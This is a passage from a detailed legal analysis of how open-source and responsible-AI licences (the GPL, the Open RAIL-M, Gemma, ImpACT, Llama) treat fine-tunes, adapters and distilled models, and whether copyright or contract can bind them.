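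The Conservancy also found a more direct contradiction. Section 4 of the AGPL lets licensees charge "any price or no price" for copies, while the Commons Clause forbids them to sell copies. The Conservancy applied California law, which resolves such conflicts according to the contract's general purpose. According to the AGPL's preamble, that purpose is to keep the program free for all its users. Neo4j could reply that a clause added to a standard form usually shows what the person who added it wanted. The Conservancy answered that this rule favours terms written for a particular transaction, but Neo4j offered the same terms to everyone.

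Neo4j asked the court not to consider this brief. The German technology site heise reported in *Possible precedent* that the Conservancy's attempt to submit it had failed. In March 2025 the FSF announced its own brief, saying that Neo4j's objections had misrepresented the FSF's position. The FSF's drafting notes are good evidence of what it intended, because in them it complains specifically of "program authors" who add restrictions to the GPL, and Neo4j was in that position. The notes are weaker evidence of what Neo4j and its users agreed. Kühn, who took part in the drafting, accepts that a drafter's intention does not override the words of the licence.

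The FSF had also sent Neo4j a cease-and-desist letter in November 2023 that objected to Neo4j's use of the AGPL's name and text. Neo4j eventually removed the files concerned and stopped offering its software under the AGPLv3. The FSF thinks Neo4j implicitly admitted by this that the FSF was right about the Commons Clause, but Neo4j may just have wanted to avoid a second dispute.

Kühn reported in April 2026 that the case had ended in a voluntary dismissal before the Ninth Circuit decided the second appeal. The only appellate ruling on the removal clause is therefore the unpublished one from 2022. Other courts do not have to follow Davila's reading, but a licensor could still cite it to support an added restriction.

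The same clause is now at issue in a dispute over OnlyOffice, a set of office programs under the AGPLv3. Its developer, Ascensio, requires distributors to keep the OnlyOffice logo but refuses them any right to use its trademarks. Nextcloud and IONOS removed the logo requirement when they made their own version, Euro-Office. Ascensio says the logo is one of the legal notices that section 7 permits. Kühn replies that a logo is not a legal notice, and the FSF also believes recipients may remove the requirement, as devtake's *The FSF just told OnlyOffice it can't use AGPLv3 to block forks* reports.

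### Use restrictions on a GPL model

These arguments can apply to models if copyright protects their weights. The GPL can cover more than software, since version 3 defines "the Program" as any copyrightable work licensed under it. If weights are not copyrightable, they fall outside that definition.

Suppose A trains a model from scratch and releases it under GPLv3 with a notice forbidding medical advice. B deletes the notice, fine-tunes the model and publishes it under the plain GPL. On the FSF's reading, A's licence gave B the right to delete the notice. On Davila's reading, A was free to add the ban, and B may be liable for removing it. The wording of section 7 supports B, but the only court to examine the question closely ruled the other way. GPLv2 has no removal clause for B to rely on.

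A's position is weaker if the release includes other people's GPL work. Kühn made this point about Neo4j, which had accepted code from outside contributors. Unless the contributors have granted A broader rights, A is a licensee of their work and section 10 applies to A as well.

A can avoid the argument by not using the GPL. Siewicz explains that the FSF lets people use the GPL's wording in their own licence if they give it a different name, leave out the preamble and do not mention GNU. A could omit the removal clause and write the ban into the main text. The new licence would not be open source, and B could not combine the model with GPL material in a single published work.

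The result is clearer when a fine-tuner adds the restriction. Suppose A releases a model under the plain GPLv3, and B fine-tunes it on hospital records and publishes the new weights with a ban on using them to diagnose patients without a doctor. Section 10 forbids B, as a licensee, from adding this ban. C may remove it even on Davila's reading, because an upstream licensee added it. A could also act against B for breaking the licence, relying on cases such as *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which a US appeals court held that breaking an open-source licence's conditions can infringe copyright.

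B cannot make the ban valid by applying it only to the fine-tuning, because section 7 lets people add terms to their own material only from the six permitted categories. Nobody could separate B's material from A's in a full fine-tune, either.

An adapter gives B more freedom. The GPL covers a "modified version" only if making it required copyright permission, so B's adapter raises the same uncertainty as one made for a model under EPL 1.0. If the adapter is not a derivative work, B may publish it separately under a licence that forbids unsupervised diagnosis. A hospital may combine it with A's model for its own use. But if the hospital publishes the merged weights, the GPL requires it to leave out the ban, which B's licence may require it to keep.

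B may still train the model to refuse to diagnose patients and publish the result under the plain GPL, because the ban on further restrictions applies to licence terms, not to how the model behaves. C or anyone else may then train the refusals away, and B cannot forbid it.

### What happened when researchers encoded the GPL

Duan and colleagues tested how software licences work on models by turning the licences into rules that a computer can apply. Their program, MG Analyzer, takes a description of how someone made a model, including the materials, their licences and each step, such as training or combining. It works out which licence the result should carry and reports possible conflicts.

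Each rule specifies an action, the type of input and the type of output. Under one GPLv3 rule, for example, combining code with other code produces a derivative that needs a compatible licence. Anyone who publishes it must include the licence, keep the notices, disclose the source, describe their changes and add no terms that conflict with the GPL's freedoms. If another part of the model comes with a use restriction, the program can report a "GNU Freedom Conflict".

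Applied literally, this rule would never cover a model, because it refers only to code. The researchers therefore set the program to treat weights and training text as equivalent to source code, so that it would find as many legal risks as possible. They note that it reports fewer problems with this setting off. Its warnings show what the GPL would require if a court read "source code" this way.

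The GPL defines source code, much as EPL 2.0 does, as the preferred form for making changes, which makes that reading possible but awkward. Fine-tuners usually prefer the weights, but a developer who wants to correct something the model learned from its training data might prefer the data and the training program. If the data and training program are the source, the weights are more like a compiled program, and anyone who distributes them under the GPL must provide whatever is needed to generate them. A fine-tuner who received only the weights could not do that.

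The term "aggregate" is also ambiguous. In the GPL, it means a collection of separate works stored side by side, and the licence does not spread from one to the others. In machine learning, "model aggregation" can mean blending several models' weights into one. Duan and colleagues decided that such a blend is not an aggregate under the GPL, because nobody can easily separate the parts again. Their rules sensibly treat it as a modification.

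In their main test, the researchers combined PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under the AGPLv3, with CKIP-Transformers, a Chinese one under the GPLv3, and supposed that a company sold access to the result online. The program assigned the AGPLv3 to the combined model and warned that the company had to disclose its source. When the company instead sold text the model had generated, the warning disappeared. It also disappeared when the company hosted PhoBERT alone and unchanged, because the AGPL's network clause applies only to modified versions. The ordinary GPL has no such clause, so hosting a model does not trigger its duty to share source.

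Duan and colleagues conclude from results like these that a licensee can "close-source" a GPL model without violating any terms. That is right for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, but not for one that publishes a fine-tune, since the researchers' own rules would require that company to share the new weights under the GPL.

They also scored each licence out of 4 for clarity and out of 10 for freedom, deducting points from the freedom score for restrictions on copies, derivatives and uses.

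| Licence | Clarity | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| GPLv2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| GPLv3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| AGPLv3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| OpenRAIL-M | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The OpenRAIL-M licences score higher for freedom than the GPL. They lose a point for forbidding certain uses, but the GPL loses more for requiring people to share source and keep the same terms. The researchers warn that their score does not measure freedom as the free-software movement understands it. It counts the limits on the next developer but not the permissions that those limits preserve for later users.

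Duan and colleagues also found a case in which use restrictions disappeared from later licences. The developers of a small model called SmolLM-360M-Instruct trained it on everyday conversations generated with Meta's Llama 3.1, whose licence restricts certain uses. The conversations and the small model both carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and neither's documentation mentions Meta's restrictions. MG Analyzer produced a warning that the restrictions might still apply. The researchers acknowledge the counterargument that Meta's licence does not cover the small model, because its developers used Llama's output, not Llama itself, to train it.

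## The BLOOM licence and its successors

Under EPL 1.0 or the GPL, the status of an adapter depends on whether a court would call it a derivative work. In 2022 model developers began to write their own definitions. The most influential came from BigScience, which had trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. BigScience (2022) had applied Apache 2.0 to resources used in developing BLOOM, but wanted to forbid certain uses of the model. Its licence for BLOOM, dated 19 May 2022, lists the forbidden uses and defines which later models the restrictions cover. In August the project issued a version for any model, the Open RAIL-M from the clinic example, and kept the definition word for word.

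RAIL stands for "Responsible AI License". According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, such a licence combines use restrictions with a flow-down clause. "Open" means that the licensed material is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it, as long as they keep the restrictions. The initiative, founded in 2019, helped write the BLOOM licence.

### Which models count as derivatives

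The Open RAIL-M's definition of "Derivatives of the Model" has three parts:

- all modifications to the model;
- works based on the model;
- any other model made by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" of the original, "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly".

Activations are the intermediate values a model calculates while processing text. Only the second part resembles the definition in American copyright law. The other two describe things developers do to models, so a developer can often apply them without predicting how a court would treat copyright in weights.

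B's full fine-tune, trained on Portuguese customer-service conversations, is clearly a modification, and so is a quantised copy. If B averages A's model with another, the result is a modification of both. The definition sets no minimum share, so A's restrictions would apply even if A's model were one of ten in the average. If the other model has its own list of forbidden uses, B can usually include both lists, since a user can obey both.

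A separate adapter is harder to classify. It leaves A's model unmodified, and it is not obviously "any other model", because it cannot run by itself. Training the adapter uses the activations of A's model, but B's aim is to change how that model performs. The adapter fits best under "works based on the Model". B could argue that BigScience took this phrase from copyright law, where depending on another work is not enough to make something a work based on it. A could reply that the same definition includes models trained on synthetic text, so its drafters evidently meant to go beyond copyright. A's reading is more convincing, because a set of corrections to one particular model is based on that model in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

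The answer matters less to the adapter's users than to B. A clinic needs a copy of A's model to run the adapter, and if it downloads that copy from A, A's licence forbids using it for medical advice. If B leaves the ban out of the adapter's terms, the clinic may overlook it, but A's terms still apply to the base model.

A modification of a model falls within the definition whatever its purpose. Suppose an engineering firm trains A's language model on vibration readings until all it can do is predict which bearing in a machine will fail. The firm might argue that A's restrictions no longer apply, because the new model does not "perform similarly" to the old one. But that requirement refers to "the other model", a phrase that appears only in the third part of the definition, so it does not limit modifications.

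The firm's best response is that the third part expressly mentions models "initialized" from A's weights. If every such model were already a modification, BigScience would have had no reason to add a requirement about purpose. But that requirement still has a use when a developer copies only a piece of a model. A developer might take BLOOM's embedding table, which converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and use it in a new model that sorts chemical patents. The new model starts with some of BLOOM's weights but is not meant to perform like BLOOM, and few people would call it a modified BLOOM. It is unclear whether it is a "work based on" BLOOM. The bearing model is an altered copy of the whole of A's model, so the first part very probably covers it.

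The licence also gives no measure of similarity. Performing similarly could mean doing the same kinds of task, giving the same answers or making about as many mistakes. Because "in order to" refers to the developer's purpose, a failed imitation might count and an accidental close match might not. These doubts matter most for distilled models that share no weights with their teachers, since A would have to rely mainly on the third part.

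### What the flow-down clause requires

In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative compares the flow-down clause to copyleft. The comparison is only partly right. Copyleft passes on the whole licence, while paragraph 4 of the Open RAIL-M lets B put "additional or different" terms on a fine-tune as long as they include A's use restrictions. B can charge for the fine-tune and forbid customers to modify or resell it. A customer could therefore be bound by all of A's use restrictions but have few of the freedoms A gave B.

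The initiative gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model for a chatbot and sells the result under a commercial licence, which must contain the use restrictions. The company has the same duty if it offers only online access, because the Open RAIL-M counts hosting as distribution. The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, a compliance guide from the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, tells developers who distribute a derivative of BLOOM to apply the same use restrictions.

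It is less clear who can act when a user ignores the licence's restrictions. Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell could not tell from the licence whether BigScience or the victim could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. The licence requires restrictions to be "included as an enforceable provision by You". This could mean that the company must be able to enforce the restrictions, or only that it must put them in its agreement.

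A victim who wanted to sue would have to show that the parties to the contract intended it to benefit outsiders. The Software Freedom Conservancy was making a similar argument about the GPL in a lawsuit against Vizio, whose televisions it had bought.

Mitchell also criticises the last sentence of paragraph 5, which tells licensees to "require" their users to "comply" with the restrictions, but not to make them *agree* to comply. To a lawyer, "agree" is the word that signals a contract. According to Mitchell, a stronger licence could clearly bind users, oblige later developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to earlier developers, and let people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves.

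The licence's preamble says that BigScience added the restrictions "in order for the licensor to be able to enforce the license". The definition of "Licensor" includes people who distribute the model as well as its owner, which suggests that both A and B may enforce the terms. But they may not have a claim against every later user, and these passages don't oblige them to act or give a victim a claim.

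In 2022, before Mitchell's criticism, BigScience had left enforcement to the discretion of whoever adopts the licence, and argued that the restrictions deter misuse because enforcement is always possible. The RAIL Initiative recommends that a licensor who finds a descendant published without the restrictions first contact the uploader, who may have made a mistake, then ask the hosting site to consider removing the model, and go to court only as a last resort. Outsiders may also report misuse. This guidance makes it fairly clear that B need not police its customers, but the initiative's examples do not include A suing a clinic that got the model from B.

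### How later licences changed the definition

BigCode, a research collaboration that builds models for writing code, adapted the Open RAIL-M in two stages. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* describes an interim version that added a ban on generating malware and dropped a duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. It treats a coding assistant built on a fine-tuned BigCode model as a derivative, so the restrictions must appear in the assistant's terms of use. The licensor of an Open RAIL-M model reserves the right to restrict it remotely, but the paper acknowledges that BigCode's models have no built-in mechanism for this.

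In its final licence, BigCode removed "works based on the Model" and the requirement about similar performance. The remaining wording covers "all changes to the Model" and any other model created or initialised by transferring patterns from it. Neither the engineering firm nor the developer who reused an embedding table could argue that this wording excludes their models. A separate adapter probably counts as a set of changes.

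The drawback is that BigCode's definition is much wider. Suppose a developer uses a BigCode model to write thousands of insecure programs, then trains a small detector to recognise them. The detector cannot write code, but the developer has arguably transferred patterns from the model's output into it. The third part of BigScience's definition would not cover the detector, because the developer did not want it to perform like the original model.

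BigCode's licence also addresses some of Mitchell's concerns, intentionally or not. Users "agree" not to break the restrictions, and compliance is a condition of the licence's permissions. By its own terms, the licence is both a copyright and patent licence and a contract between the user and the licensor. BigCode also dropped the word "irrevocable" from the copyright permission. The licensor therefore has a clearer claim against a direct licensee, though the position of someone further down the chain is still uncertain.

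The OpenAtom Model License, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces in Chinese and English, keeps the purpose requirement and lists fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation as ways of making another model perform similarly. The engineering firm has a slightly better argument here than under BigScience's wording, because the licence seems to treat fine-tuning as a kind of imitation.

#### Gemma

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to older models in its open-weight Gemma family, define "Model Derivatives" in almost the same three parts as BigScience did. Google added that outputs themselves are not derivatives, so a hospital that publishes a leaflet written by Gemma does not have to attach Google's restrictions to it. But if a developer trains another model on thousands of such leaflets so that it performs like Gemma, that model is a derivative.

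The flow-down clause also follows BigScience closely. Redistributors must include the use restrictions in their own agreements as an enforceable provision, notify recipients of them and supply a copy of Google's terms. Any terms they add must not conflict with Google's. Most of the restrictions are in a separate online policy, and the terms do not specify a dated version of it, so a redistributor may have to check that its own agreement still matches the policy. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the developer must delete its derivatives as well as its copies of Gemma.

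#### ImpACT

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research organisation, planned to use its ImpACT licences first for its OLMo language models. Its summary of the licences gives examples of derivatives instead of a single test. They include a fine-tune, an application that uses the weights, another model trained on data derived from the weights, and the "diff", meaning the changes to a model's weights or parameters.

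AI2 counts a "diff" itself as a derivative, which closes the gap that EPL 2.0 leaves for companies that publish only their changes. An adapter is a compressed version of such a diff, so it very probably counts too. AI2 also includes applications, so a company can make a derivative without training anything.

AI2 also varies the terms with the risk it assigns to each release. People may distribute both the original and their derivatives if the risk is low, only their derivatives if it is medium, and neither if it is high. The medium category is odd for models, because a developer could make a trivial change to the weights and publish what is practically the original. Anyone who distributes a derivative must put the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement. AI2 may publicly name a licensee who breaks those restrictions and does not resolve the matter within 30 days.

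#### Llama

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) uses the term "derivative works" but does not define it. California law governs the agreement, so a court would probably start from American copyright law, under which the status of adapters is uncertain. Other parts of the licence rely less on the term. Anyone who distributes an AI model that *contains* any of Meta's Llama materials must display "Built with Llama" and supply a copy of the agreement with those materials. This would normally cover a full fine-tune or a merge. In its published answers to developers, Meta allows fine-tuning Llama for other languages, subject to the licence and its use policy.

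The agreement does not require B to write Meta's use restrictions into its own licence. Anyone who uses "any portion or element" of the Llama materials agrees to Meta's terms, which include the use policy. Meta thus tries to contract with each user directly, which avoids Mitchell's question about who can enforce the restrictions. This depends on C accepting Meta's terms by using the model, and C may never have seen them if B left out the copy.

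Llama's licences have separate terms for models trained on its outputs. Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* forbade using outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivative works. By the time of the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, developers who used outputs to train a model and then distributed it had to begin its name with "Llama". The Llama 4 licence has the same rule and does not include the Llama 2 ban. The rule applies even if the model contains no Llama weights, but it governs only the name. Meta's use policy covers use of the Llama materials, so on the face of it, the policy does not bind someone who runs such a model.

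| Licence | Separate adapter | Model trained only on outputs | Use restrictions on redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open RAIL-M | Probably a derivative | A derivative if meant to perform similarly | Include them in the new agreement |
| BigCode's final licence | Probably a modification | A modification, whatever its purpose | Include them, or others that achieve the same purpose |
| Gemma Terms of Use | Probably a derivative | A derivative if meant to perform similarly | Include them in the new agreement |
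| ImpACT | Very probably a derivative | A derivative | Include them in an enforceable agreement, if distribution is allowed |
| Llama 4 | Uncertain | Must have "Llama" at the start of its name | Supply Meta's agreement with any Llama materials |

### Standard clauses and their critics

Developers who adapted these licences changed the lists of forbidden uses as well as the definitions. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, dropped BigScience's bans on undisclosed machine-generated content and on impersonation, according to the RAIL Initiative. Another version, OpenRAIL++-M, left the list blank for each developer to fill in. BigCode narrowed the ban on medical advice to advice intended to replace a professional's. A clinic that used a model to draft explanations for a doctor to check might comply with BigCode's terms but break BigScience's.

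In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), McDuff and colleagues argued that clauses should be more uniform because too much variety would confuse users and weaken the licences. They counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with responsible AI licences at the end of 2023. They still wanted developers to be able to adapt the restrictions to a field such as medicine, and proposed tools to help them choose from standard clauses. Standard clauses would make it easier for lawyers to compare two models' terms and for developers to combine the models.

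Standard wording would not make the licences open source, because they would still ban particular uses. The RAIL Initiative accepts this but argues that developers should be able to discourage harmful uses of what they release. It calls its licences "open" in a looser sense.

A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar raised the more practical objection that a one-page list of harms cannot be as precise as criminal and product liability laws, which often run to hundreds of pages, with thousands more of court decisions to interpret them. The lawyer also expected the restrictions to affect some users far more than others. A ban on medical advice might work because hospitals and makers of medical devices have staff who check licences, but people who harass others online do not read licence agreements. If that is right, the restrictions mostly influence organisations that already take legal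 advice, and these may choose a model with simpler terms instead.

Broad definitions of derivatives have also drawn criticism. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, participants considered a draft licence that would apply to models trained on another model's outputs. One compared it to graphics software whose licence set conditions on every image made with it, which nobody would accept as open source. Another replied that the draft covered only new models that depended on the licensed one, and that a developer who downloaded the original had agreed to this. The two cases do differ, but BigCode's insecure-code detector shows that a definition can extend far beyond models that imitate the original.

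### The return to permissive licences

Some large developers have since stopped using these definitions for new models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), published on 2 April, announced that the model would be the first in its family under Apache 2.0. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google wanted to give developers well-understood terms and let them build on its models without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

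Chinese developers had moved to permissive licences earlier. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that contained BigScience's definition of derivatives and a list of forbidden uses, then released R1 under the MIT licence the next month. Alibaba had used its own licence for some earlier Qwen models, but released the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in April 2025.

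These licences require developers to pass on little more than notices, so it matters much less whether a model counts as a derivative. B does not have to forbid anything when it fine-tunes Gemma 4, though it may add a ban of its own. Earlier Gemma models remain under the older terms, so a developer who fine-tunes one today must still pass on Google's restrictions.

Meta has used both approaches. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a home computer, under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it released a model with 816 billion weights under its own Muse Model License, which has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The company Unsloth lists its quantised copy of the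 larger model, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under the same licence.

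## Whether licence terms bind without copyright in the weights

A model licence can define "derivative" as broadly as its author likes, but the definition only matters to people the licence binds. Copyright binds anyone who copies a protected work without permission, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If copyright does not protect model weights, the licensor has to rely on contract, and someone who got the model from a licensee may not have agreed to any terms.

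### Conditions and promises

Even when copyright protects a work, breaking its licence is not always infringement. The leading American decision on this point for open-source licences is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that produced DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips in model trains. Its Artistic License let people change and distribute the program "provided that" they marked their changes and met at least one further requirement, such as making the changes freely available. Matthew Katzer's company put parts of DecoderPro into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes.

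The trial judge thought the licence's permission was so broad that these requirements were only promises, which lawyers call covenants. The owner can sue for breach of contract if a licensee breaks a promise, but a licensee who fails to meet a condition had no permission to copy, so the owner can sue for infringement. The Federal Circuit held that the requirements were conditions, because the licence described them that way and because the phrase "provided that" usually creates a condition under California law.

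The distinction affected which remedies Jacobsen could seek. Contract damages normally compensate for a financial loss, and both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate one for a program that Jacobsen gave away. In a copyright claim, he could ask for an injunction, and courts in California at the time presumed that infringement caused the kind of harm that justifies one. Stanford CIS (2008), a university centre whose lawyer argued for Creative Commons and other outside groups in the case, says that the interests the court recognised included ensuring that the licence accompanies the work. A flow-down clause has the same purpose.

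Jacobsen's victory was less complete in practice, because the trial judge refused the injunction again in 2009 for lack of evidence that harm was likely. The Ninth Circuit later abandoned the presumption of harm.

The decision also helps A less than it helped Jacobsen. Katzer accepted that Jacobsen owned a copyright, whereas B could deny that A has one. A later case, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), also limited the kinds of condition that copyright can enforce. Players of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft were using a program that played it for them, which Blizzard's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that these players had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because the ban did not concern copying, distribution or any other right that copyright gives an owner. Otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by making the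 licence conditional on users avoiding it.

On that reasoning, the two main terms of A's licence have different legal force even if copyright protects the weights. The flow-down clause controls how B distributes the model, so B could infringe by leaving out the ban on medical advice. The ban controls what a clinic does with the model's answers. A could argue that running a model copies its weights into a computer's memory, and that the clinic may make this copy only while it obeys the ban. But Blizzard's players also copied the game into memory, and the court still treated the ban on automatic play as a promise. Breaching a use restriction therefore might not infringe copyright, even if the licence calls the restriction a condition, as BigCode's does.

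### Why copyright may not protect weights

Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably does not protect most model weights, because no human wrote them and because they are functional.

The authorship argument starts from guidance that the U.S. Copyright Office issued in 2023 on AI-generated material. A person who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare does not choose the rhymes or the words, so the Office does not consider that person the poem's author. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar, because the developer chooses the data and the method but does not choose the individual weights. A program calculates billions of them, starting from random numbers.

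American courts have upheld the requirement of a human author. They ruled against Stephen Thaler, who tried to register copyright in an image and named an AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. The case does not settle whether copyright protects model weights, because a model developer would claim to be the author, which Thaler did not.

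The second argument is that copyright does not cover a "procedure, process, system, method of operation", whatever form it takes. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so they may be a method of this kind. A developer would reply that compiled programs also consist of numbers that control what a computer does, and American courts have protected them since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike compiled programs, are not a translation of code that a person wrote. This distinction is fair, but it repeats the authorship argument. Function alone cannot rule out protection, since compiled programs are functional and still protected.

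A might try to rely on copyright in something other than the weights. The software A supplies to run the model is probably protected, but B can usually run the same weights with someone else's software. A may also have copyright in its selection of training data, if the selection was creative enough. Henderson and Lemley doubt that downloading whatever is available and filtering it automatically would qualify. Even if it did, B receives the weights and not the dataset.

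### The case for protection

During training, developers decide which texts to include and how often to repeat them, write example conversations, and choose which answers to reward. They could compare these choices to a photographer's. In 1884 the Supreme Court protected a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had produced the image, because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting.

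The comparison is imperfect because the photographer's choices are visible in the picture, while a developer's choices are much harder to find in a table of weights. Developers also make many of those choices to reduce the error rate, not to express anything. Henderson and Lemley consider a developer with a more expressive aim, who trains a model whose answers reflect particular political views. They conclude that even this developer controls the individual weights no more directly than someone writing a prompt controls the output.

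Henderson and Lemley also imagine a developer who trains a model to memorise text the developer owns, and then argues that anyone who copies the model copies the text. They doubt that an AI company would want to argue this in court. Authors suing AI companies make the same argument about their own books.

The EU has a database right, separate from copyright and absent in the United States, but it probably does not protect model weights. It protects a collection of data for 15 years if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. It does not require a human author, and training a large model requires investment. But the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also decided in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that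 money spent on creating data does not count. Training creates the weights, so most of its cost would probably be excluded. The right is also generally limited to makers based in Europe, so an American company could not normally claim it.

United Kingdom law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work with no human author as its author, and that person could be a model's developer. A court would still have to accept that a file of weights is a literary work and that it is original. The government has also consulted on abolishing this rule.

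These replies show that protection is possible, especially outside the United States, but not that it is likely enough for A to depend on it.

### What follows for B and C

If copyright does not protect A's weights, B's fine-tune cannot be a derivative work of them in the copyright sense. Nobody has an exclusive right to adapt unprotected numbers, so B may copy them, change them and publish the result without infringing copyright. It would no longer matter whether an adapter is a derivative work under EPL 1.0, since neither an adapter nor a full fine-tune would need permission.

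Henderson and Lemley say that without copyright, a traditional copyleft licence becomes "relatively meaningless". The licence offers permission to copy in return for compliance, and B would not need that permission. A's definition of a derivative would still have some effect, but only as a term in a contract with people who accepted it.

B may well have accepted it. Meta, for example, requires people who download Llama from its official pages to agree to its terms first. American courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement. They are less willing to enforce terms available only through a link the user had no particular reason to notice. Chae and colleagues give Alibaba's Qwen models as an example of weak notice. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the models' documentation nor their licences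 mention it, so a developer could download and adapt Qwen without learning that the policy exists.

If B's terms include the ban on medical advice and C accepts them, C has a contract with B, a relationship lawyers call privity. A is not a party to that contract, and could enforce the ban only if the law treated A as someone the contract was meant to benefit. If B left the ban out, C has not promised anyone to follow it. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly upload copies of models with the licence terms changed or missing.

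A might argue that C accepted the original licence by using the model, but that would be difficult to establish if C had never seen the licence. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data had broken Meta's terms by collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach that data without logging in. C can likewise get B's model without dealing with A.

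The argument is stronger if B included a copy of A's licence and C read it. But a contract normally requires each side to give something in return. A gave B a copy of the model, but C got its copy from B. If the weights are unprotected, C does not need A's permission to use them either, so A would have to identify something else that it gave C.

| What happens | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
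|---|---|---|
| B accepts A's licence and publishes a fine-tune without the ban | Infringement, if passing on the ban is a condition; perhaps also breach of contract | Breach of contract, unless federal law blocks the claim |
| C downloads that fine-tune without knowing about A's licence | Probably infringement, because B could not give C permission to copy A's weights | Probably no claim against C |
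| C accepts B's terms, including the ban, and then gives medical advice | Breach of C's contract with B; A's rights are uncertain | The same, unless federal law blocks the claim |

Even a successful contract claim against B might achieve little. Because A gave the model away, its loss from the missing ban would be hard to value in money, as Jacobsen's was. A court might order B to add the ban to future copies, but the order would not bind people who had already downloaded the model.

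### When federal law blocks the contract claim

American contract law is mostly state law. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This could prevent A from using a contract to get the control over copying that it lacks under copyright law.

Courts disagree about how often this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit enforced terms that came with a database of telephone listings. The court reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because a contract affects only its parties. Many courts have followed the decision.

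The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for infringement. The court held that the Copyright Act pre-empted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying. Pre-emption can also apply when the copied material has no copyright protection. An Eleventh Circuit decision from 2004 held instead that the Act does not pre-empt claims about ideas, which copyright never covers. In that court, A might do better by agreeing that its weights are an unprotected method.

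State law can also be pre-empted because it interferes with the purposes of the Copyright Act. Judge William Alsup relied on this ground in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which X, formerly Twitter, sued a company for collecting and selling its users' public posts, which X did not own. Alsup found that X used standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of users, to create "its own private copyright system". The same ruling defeated X's claim that Bright Data had interfered with its contracts, which A might otherwise try against C. Alsup distinguished X's terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A free model licence that anyone can accept with a click looks more like X's terms. A would be safer with a negotiated licence, especially if it included a promise to pay, which makes some courts less likely to find pre-emption.

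Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the most vulnerable. They see a similar risk for terms that restrict copying and modification or control the names of later models. They think some narrow restrictions on harmful use might survive.

A's ban on medical advice does not resemble copyright, so a contract claim against someone who agreed to it has a good chance of avoiding pre-emption. The flow-down clause is more likely to be pre-empted because it controls how B distributes altered copies, and copyright also regulates distribution and adaptation. Yet the ban cannot reach C without that clause. If copyright did protect the weights, the flow-down clause would be easier to enforce than the ban, which would face the problem that Blizzard had.

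Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly. They accept that weak licences leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse, but they object to companies creating rights for themselves through standard terms. A statute would also apply to C whether or not B passed on A's licence.

### What courts have decided about the contents of models

Several recent cases concern works that AI companies used for training, but none decided whether a developer owns its weights or whether a model licence binds the maker of a descendant. They therefore help with A's position only by analogy.

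In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued Stability, which had trained Stable Diffusion on many pictures from the internet. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, but it continued to argue that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but found that the weights had never stored Getty's pictures, even though training on the pictures had changed the weights. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, about generated images that carried its watermarks. Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

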